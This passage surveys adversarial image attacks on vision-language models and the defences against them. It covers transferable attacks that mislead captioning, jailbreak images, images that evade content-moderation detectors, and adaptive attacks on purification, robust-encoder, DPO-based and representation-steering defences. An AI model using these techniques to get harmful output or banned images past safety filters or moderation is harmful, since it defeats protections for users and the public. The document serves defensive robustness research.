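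*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents O-Attack, which changes a source picture, say of a kitchen, so that three CLIP encoders represent it like a target picture, say of a street market, and like captions of the target. Earlier attacks compared only the encoders' final outputs, while O-Attack compares several of the later layers. It also randomly switches off parts of the encoders during optimisation to keep the image from depending on the quirks of any one encoder.

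Nie and colleagues asked each victim model to caption both the altered picture and the target. They counted the attack as successful if a language model rated the similarity of the two captions above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. By this fairly lenient standard, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on ten models that they class as frontier commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. A 2025 attack using the same three encoders averaged 36.2%. A few of the ten models, such as Kimi K2.5, also have downloadable weights.

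These figures are for a budget of 16/255. On six of the models, the average fell from 81.4% at that budget to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255.

The altered images also misled models on tasks other than captioning. Across six commercial models, average accuracy on questions about the source pictures fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. Nie and colleagues then asked two newer models to identify pictures with violent, sexual, shocking or illegal content. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unaltered pictures but only 9.1% of the altered ones, and Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. An attacker could therefore get banned pictures past a moderation system without a jailbreak. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and on GPT-5.5 high reasoning effort raised the success rate of the captioning attack from 64% to 70%.

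Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report success rates of up to 93% on a set of commercial models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6). Their method does not query the target while making the image. Instead, it covers parts of the picture, checks how an open model's description changes, and concentrates the perturbation on the parts that matter most.

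### Why perception attacks transfer and jailbreaks mostly don't

None of these studies compared the two kinds of attack under the same conditions, so any explanation of the difference is partly inference. The number of possible images can't fully explain it, because that number is just as large for a perception attack.

A more likely reason is that a perception attack relies on something all VLMs have to learn. Every developer trains the encoder and connector so that a picture of a market leads the language model to write about a market. Two models may represent a market differently, but both have a representation that means "market", and an image that produces it in one model has a good chance of producing it in the other. Nie and colleagues found that the later layers of CLIP represent pictures in much the same way as the vision encoder of InternVL 3.5, one of the models they attacked.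 When they amplified the perturbations, they also found outlines of objects from the target picture.

A typical jailbreak image looks like noise and has no meaning that different models could all recognise. It probably works by producing vectors that no ordinary picture would produce, and training does not push different connectors to process such a picture in the same way. The letter-like shapes in UltraBreak's images are consistent with this explanation, since they are closer to something every VLM has learned to recognise.

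Safety training and optimisation methods may also matter. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests but not to doubt what they see, so a jailbreak has an extra safeguard to overcome. Perception attacks have used random cropping and similar tricks for years, while Schaeffer and colleagues used plain gradient descent. UltraBreak's gains from such tricks suggest that part of the gap comes from the optimisation method.

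### Doing without the target's gradients

If an image's meaning transfers between models, an attacker can put the forbidden part of a request in the image instead of the text. *Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) describes an attack that needs access only to a vision encoder. The attacker optimises an innocent-looking image until the encoder gives it a representation similar to that of a forbidden image, then types a harmless-sounding question about it. Many open VLMs use CLIP as their encoder, so the attacker can often do this without access to the language model.

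*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) uses no gradients. For VLMs, the attacker writes the request in a picture, randomly varies details such as the lettering and layout, and submits new versions until the model answers one. Success depends on how many tries the attacker gets, so the results aren't comparable with those for a single optimised image.

An attacker can also use the target's answers to guide the optimisation. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's best success rate rose from 93% to 97% when they used the target itself, rather than an open model, to test the effect of covering parts of the picture.

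*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for jailbreaks. The attack trains two small classifiers on a target's responses to earlier attack images, one to predict whether the target will answer and the other to predict whether the answer will be harmful. The classifiers have gradients, so the attacker can optimise images against them in place of the target. The attack also optimises a curve of images between two that already work on the surrogate. On Qwen3-VL, all 21 images sampled from such a curve succeeded, compared with 12 of 21 from a straight blend of the same two images.

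With Qwen3-VL as the surrogate, the attack succeeded 70.0% of the time on InternVL 3.5 and 78.6% on Gemma 3, two open models that complied with about 5% of the plain typed requests. Without the classifier that predicts refusals, these rates fell to 39.3% and 55.6%. FORCE, a method from earlier in 2026 that changes how the image is optimised on the surrogate, reached 66.1% and 74.6% in the same tests without feedback from the target. Each of these images was made for one request, which may be easier than making a universal image, although Rando and colleagues' single-request images hadn't transferred either.

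The tests Zhang and colleagues ran in September and October 2026 included two commercial models. The attack succeeded 41.9% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17.3% and 19.7% for FigStep. The researchers give no figures for these two models without an attack, and some of the requests are mild, so the models might have answered some of them anyway. For example, the attack succeeded on 59.8% of the requests to GPT-5.6 for financial advice, a category Cui and colleagues left out of their own SafeBench tests because models may reasonably differ on whether it is harmful. Mild requests can't explain all the successes, though, because the attack also succeeded on 20.6% of the illegal-activity requests to GPT-5.6, against 4.5% for FigStep.

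Zhang and colleagues also made a universal image, which worked for 34 of 40 new requests on Qwen3-VL and 22 of 40 on InternVL 3.5. They do not report testing it on a commercial model.

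## Defences and how well they hold

Most jailbreak images fail on models they weren't optimised against. This gives commercial models some accidental protection, but it doesn't protect open models, and attacks that transfer are getting better. Researchers have therefore tried cleaning the image before the model processes it, making the vision encoder less sensitive to small changes, training or prompting the model to refuse, and checking the model's internal state for signs of an attack.

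### What counts as a fair test

A defence that stops known attacks may still fail against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that defences for image classifiers commonly just hide the gradient. The model then looks robust, but the images that would fool it still exist, and an attacker can often recover a usable gradient, as Rando and colleagues did with Chameleon's tokeniser. If the defence is randomised, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

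A defence can also look better than it is if the attack used to test it stops too early. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to make LLaVA output exact sentences and had much less success with 500 optimisation steps than with 10,000.

Defences have improved slowly even for the simpler problem of classifying small photographs. The public leaderboard RobustBench tracks accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of such photographs. At an attack budget of 8/255, the best result rose from 65.88% in October 2020 to 70.69% in August 2023. Bailey and colleagues infer that image hijacks could remain unsolved for years if they are as hard to stop. Hijacks may be harder to stop because a VLM can output any text, not just one of a fixed set of classes.

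### Cleaning the picture

DiffPure, a method from 2022, adds random noise to a picture and then restores it with a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic pictures. The noise should drown out the attacker's changes, and the diffusion model should rebuild only what an ordinary picture would contain. The noisy picture is

*x*ₜ = √αₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · η

where *x*₀ is the original, η is Gaussian noise and αₜ sets the balance between them. Qi and colleagues tried DiffPure on their jailbreak images for MiniGPT-4 with noise weights √(1 − αₜ) of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. At 0.75, the original picture has a weight of only about 0.66. The table gives the share of toxic outputs, which was 34.8% with an ordinary picture.

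| Perturbation budget | No defence | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| No limit | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

Qi and colleagues describe all three noise levels as effective, but only the middle one brought harmful output for every image close to the level seen with an ordinary picture. The image with the smallest perturbation was the hardest to clean, and it isn't clear why. The harmful output that remained in that case was mostly profanity. Identity attacks, the main subject of the sentences used to make the image, fell from 8.4% of outputs to between 2.7% and 4.0%, compared with 2.7% for an ordinary picture.

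These images were not optimised to survive DiffPure, and Qi and colleagues warn that an adaptive attack might succeed. They also note that purification only protects models that a company runs on its own servers, because someone who downloads a model can leave the defence out. In ordinary use, purification would probably also remove fine detail, such as small print, when the diffusion model rebuilds a picture from heavy noise.

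Bailey and colleagues tested two defences that need little computation, random noise and JPEG compression, on images that make LLaVA output a fixed sentence. Images with larger perturbation budgets withstood noise better. Patches optimised to work anywhere in the picture survived both heavy noise and strong compression. People can still make out the words and objects in these patches through the noise, and the researchers suspect that these features make the attack work.

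Noise did better in a more recent test by Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They attacked LLaVA-1.5 with perception attacks, which make its captions and answers wrong, rather than jailbreaks. Adding noise raised the model's scores from near zero to about the level of models with specially trained encoders, and hardly affected its scores on clean pictures. The noise seems to work because the attacked picture's vectors are unstable. As the noise increased, their cosine similarity to the clean picture's vectors rose from 0.53 to 0.71.

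The defence also held when the attacker averaged the gradient over many noisy copies. Even so, Malik and colleagues say that it does not help against an attacker who knows the defence fully, and they recommend noise only against attackers who don't know how the system processes pictures.

### Encoders that resist small changes

Schlarmann and colleagues changed the encoder itself. Their method, called FARE, fine-tunes CLIP by adversarial training, which means attacking the model during training and teaching it to resist:

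minimise over φ:  Σᵢ max ‖φ(*z*) − φ₀(*x*ᵢ)‖², where *z* is any picture within ε of *x*ᵢ

Here φ₀ is the original encoder, φ is the new one and *x*ᵢ is a training picture. PGD searches for the permitted change to the picture that moves the new encoder's vector furthest from the original encoder's vector for the clean picture. Training then adjusts the new encoder to reduce that distance. Because the target is the original vector, a developer can put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the rest. The fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

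Schlarmann and colleagues tested the encoder by trying to make LLaVA-1.5 output six chosen sentences, using 25 images for each. The attack always worked at 2/255 with the original CLIP encoder, but never at 2/255 or 4/255 with an encoder trained at ε = 4/255, even though the attacker had the defended model's gradients.

Attacks that only had to make the output wrong were more effective. At a perturbation size of 4/255, they cut LLaVA's average score on four captioning and question-answering tests from 65.0 to 26.3 with the new encoder, compared with a drop from 76.2 to 1.0 with the original.

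The new encoder also reduced jailbreaks. Schlarmann and colleagues ran the attack of Qi and colleagues on LLaVA-1.5 with 40 harmful requests:

| Perturbation budget | Original CLIP | FARE encoder |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| 16/255 | 24 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| 32/255 | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| 64/255 | 36 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

The defence held well against perturbations of up to 32/255, eight times the limit used in training. But Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate the encoder's robustness, since jailbreak attacks are still improving.

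The encoder also makes LLaVA worse on ordinary pictures. LLaVA's average score without any attack fell from 76.2 to 65.0, its accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 37.1% to 27.6%, and it more often described objects that weren't there. With an encoder trained at 2/255, the average was 71.1, but 2% of the attacks with chosen sentences succeeded at 4/255. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on naturally difficult pictures and found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

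Schlarmann and colleagues write in their abstract that attacks on users with subtly altered pictures "are no longer possible" with their encoder. That was true of the attacks they tried, but Malik and colleagues, using a version of the encoder they had retrained for larger pictures, found that attacks meant to produce a chosen caption largely succeeded again at 8/255. When attacks only had to make the caption wrong, the result depended heavily on the attacker's effort. One run at 8/255 lowered the average caption score from 87.6 to 39.0. A stronger attack, which used several reference captions and then attacked the surviving pictures again at higher numerical precision, lowered it to 13.0.

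Later work has tried to improve the training. Unlike FARE, *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses text to guide the fine-tuning. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) uses encoders trained adversarially on a large scale. Malik and colleagues also took this approach, arguing that forcing a robust encoder to imitate CLIP limits how robust it can become. They trained their encoder from the start on attacked web images and captions, then trained the rest of LLaVA to work with it.

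| Model | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE encoder | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| New encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| New encoder, then adversarial training of the VLM | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The attack is the stronger one at 8/255, and the caption scores measure agreement with human-written captions. The new encoder did better than FARE on both clean and attacked images, but even the best model lost more than half its caption score under attack. Adversarial training of the VLM helped only when the encoder was robust. With ordinary CLIP, it lowered the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the score under attack at zero. Malik and colleagues also report that their models produced much less toxic text under white-box jailbreak attacks, although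 the models were not trained against jailbreaks.

The evidence that these encoders are robust comes only from experiments. For classifiers, researchers have also developed certified defences, which prove that no change to the image smaller than a set size ε alters the answer. Qi and colleagues consider that these defences require too much computation for large models, and note that most rely on a fixed list of classes, which open-ended text doesn't have.

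A perfect robustness guarantee would ensure that a model treats every picture within ε of a clean picture much like the clean one. This would protect an honest user whose photograph someone has subtly altered, but it would not stop a user who wants to jailbreak the model. That user can submit pure static, which has no clean picture within ε of it, and the guarantee would then only mean that similar static has a similar effect. An attacker who plants a picture where only a software agent will look at it can also use static.

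### Training and prompting the model to refuse

Developers can also teach the model to refuse harmful requests that come with pictures, without changing the encoder. VLGuard is a dataset for this purpose, with safe answers for the model to imitate.

Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Adversary-Aware DPO*, tested this kind of fine-tuning with their own data, 200 harmful examples and 500 ordinary ones. They compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour a safe answer over a harmful one, and with an adversarial version of DPO that they call ADPO. Its loss for one example is

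−log σ( β log [*f*(*y*⁺ | *x* + δ) / *r*(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log [*f*(*y*⁻ | *x* + δ) / *r*(*y*⁻ | *x*)] )

where *y*⁺ is the safe answer, *y*⁻ the harmful one, *x* the picture with its typed request, and *f* the probability that the model gives an answer. The function *r* is the same probability for a fixed reference model, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to prefer the safe answer more strongly than the reference model does.

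In ordinary DPO, δ is zero. In ADPO, PGD chooses a δ that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible, so the model has to learn to refuse while under attack. The reference model has also had adversarial training. On LLaVA-1.5, the results were as follows:

| Training | One image for all requests | One image per request | Text-in-picture attack | General ability (MM-Vet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
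| None | 64.5% | 84.0% | 22.2% | 29.9 |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers | 19.0% | 76.0% | 0.5% | 28.6 |
| DPO | 12.0% | 33.0% | 0.7% | 28.9 |
| ADPO | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 24.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning almost eliminated the text-in-picture attack but hardly affected images optimised for a single request. A developer who tested only the text-in-picture attack would badly overestimate the defence. ADPO stopped nearly all attacks of both kinds, but it reduced general ability more than ordinary fine-tuning did. On the newer LLaVA-1.6, it lowered the score on a test of reading text in pictures from 500 to 433 out of 1,000.

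The test favours ADPO in two ways. Weng and colleagues used PGD to generate the training perturbations, and PGD also produced the optimised images in the test. The harmful requests for training and testing both came from the HarmBench benchmark.

AdaShield and ECSO require no training. AdaShield adds a prompt that tells the model to check the picture and the text for harmful content before answering. ECSO has the model judge whether its own answer is safe. If the model judges it unsafe, it describes the picture and answers again using the description instead of the picture, so that the refusals it learned for text can apply.

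*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared AdaShield and ECSO on harmful requests paired with computer-generated pictures, harmful keywords drawn as text, or both. It did not test either defence on optimised images. When the images combined pictures and keywords, LLaVA-1.5 complied with 84.9% of the requests on one benchmark without a defence, 29.0% with AdaShield and 31.6% with ECSO.

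AdaShield and ECSO both made the model less accurate on harmless questions. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 64.0% to 39.5% with AdaShield and to 57.8% with ECSO. The drop would probably be smaller with the full ECSO method, which normally has the model check its answer first and replaces the picture with a description only if the answer is unsafe. Wei and colleagues skipped the check and replaced every picture.

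There is reason to doubt that either method would stop optimised images. ECSO relies on the attacked model to describe the image, and Wu and colleagues showed that an image can make a captioning model write the attacker's message. Malik and colleagues tried prompts similar to AdaShield's, warning the model that someone might have tampered with the image. Under their stronger attack, these prompts only marginally helped a model with ordinary CLIP.

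Newer models also depend less on added defences against pictures that haven't been optimised. On the benchmark where LLaVA-1.5 complied with 84.9% of requests, Qwen3-VL complied with 2.4% with no added defence. But Zhang and colleagues' universal image jailbroke Qwen3-VL on most new requests.

### Detecting an attack

A system can also block inputs or answers that look suspicious. The simplest detector is a filter on the model's output, but different filters flag different amounts of content as harmful. Qi and colleagues found that one toxicity classifier flagged 67.2% of the outputs for a jailbreak image, while another flagged 61.4% for the same image. False alarms also make the model less useful.

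Other detectors alter the input in several ways and compare the model's responses, because an attack that relies on exact pixel values may stop working after a small change. This requires running the model several times per request. These detectors would probably also miss images optimised to work under many conditions, such as Bailey and colleagues' moving patches or Cui and colleagues' UltraBreak images.

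*SALLIE* (2026) presents a detector that needs only one pass through the model and no generated answer. It takes the vectors that selected layers of the language model compute at the last position of the input, scores each layer, and combines the scores to classify the input as safe or an attack. It covers both typed and visual attacks. Because it needs access to the model's internals, developers can use it but API customers can't.

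This approach works only if attacks are detectable in the model's internal representations, and the evidence on that is mixed. Wei and colleagues found that harmless requests, refused requests and successful jailbreaks had clearly different representations in three models. The models' harmful answers often included safety warnings, which suggests that the models had detected the harm but failed to refuse. However, most of the images in that analysis were not optimised. Weng and colleagues plotted LLaVA-1.5's representations of harmful requests and found that optimised images moved them towards those of harmless requests. Optimised images, which are the hardest to stop, may therefore also be harder to detect.

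Wei and colleagues used their finding to correct the model's state directly. They averaged the representations of 50 jailbreaks and 50 refusals and took the direction from the second average to the first. Their defence, JRS-Rem, measures how far the picture has pushed the model in this direction. If the push makes up more than a fifth of the picture's total effect at a given layer, JRS-Rem subtracts it:

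*h*′ = *h* − *s* · *d*

where *h* is the representation, *d* the jailbreak direction (a vector of length 1) and *s* the size of the push along it. On LLaVA-1.5, this lowered the success rate of pictures that included an optimised image from 76.1% to 11.3%. Scores on two tests of ordinary ability didn't change, and a third fell by half a point. Removing a push of the same size in a random direction had almost no effect on jailbreaks.

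Wei and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knew the jailbreak directions and the threshold and controlled the top quarter of the picture. The attacker optimised that region both to produce compliant answers and to keep the push below the threshold. An image made without knowledge of the defence succeeded on 79% of 100 requests against the undefended model and 12% against the defended one. The adaptive attack succeeded on 14%, 6% and 12% under three different weightings of its two goals.

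This is better evidence than most of these defences have, but the attack may have been weak. An attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the image made without that knowledge, which worked 12% of the time, so the 6% result suggests that the search missed better images. An attacker with the whole picture and a better search might succeed considerably more than 14% of the time.
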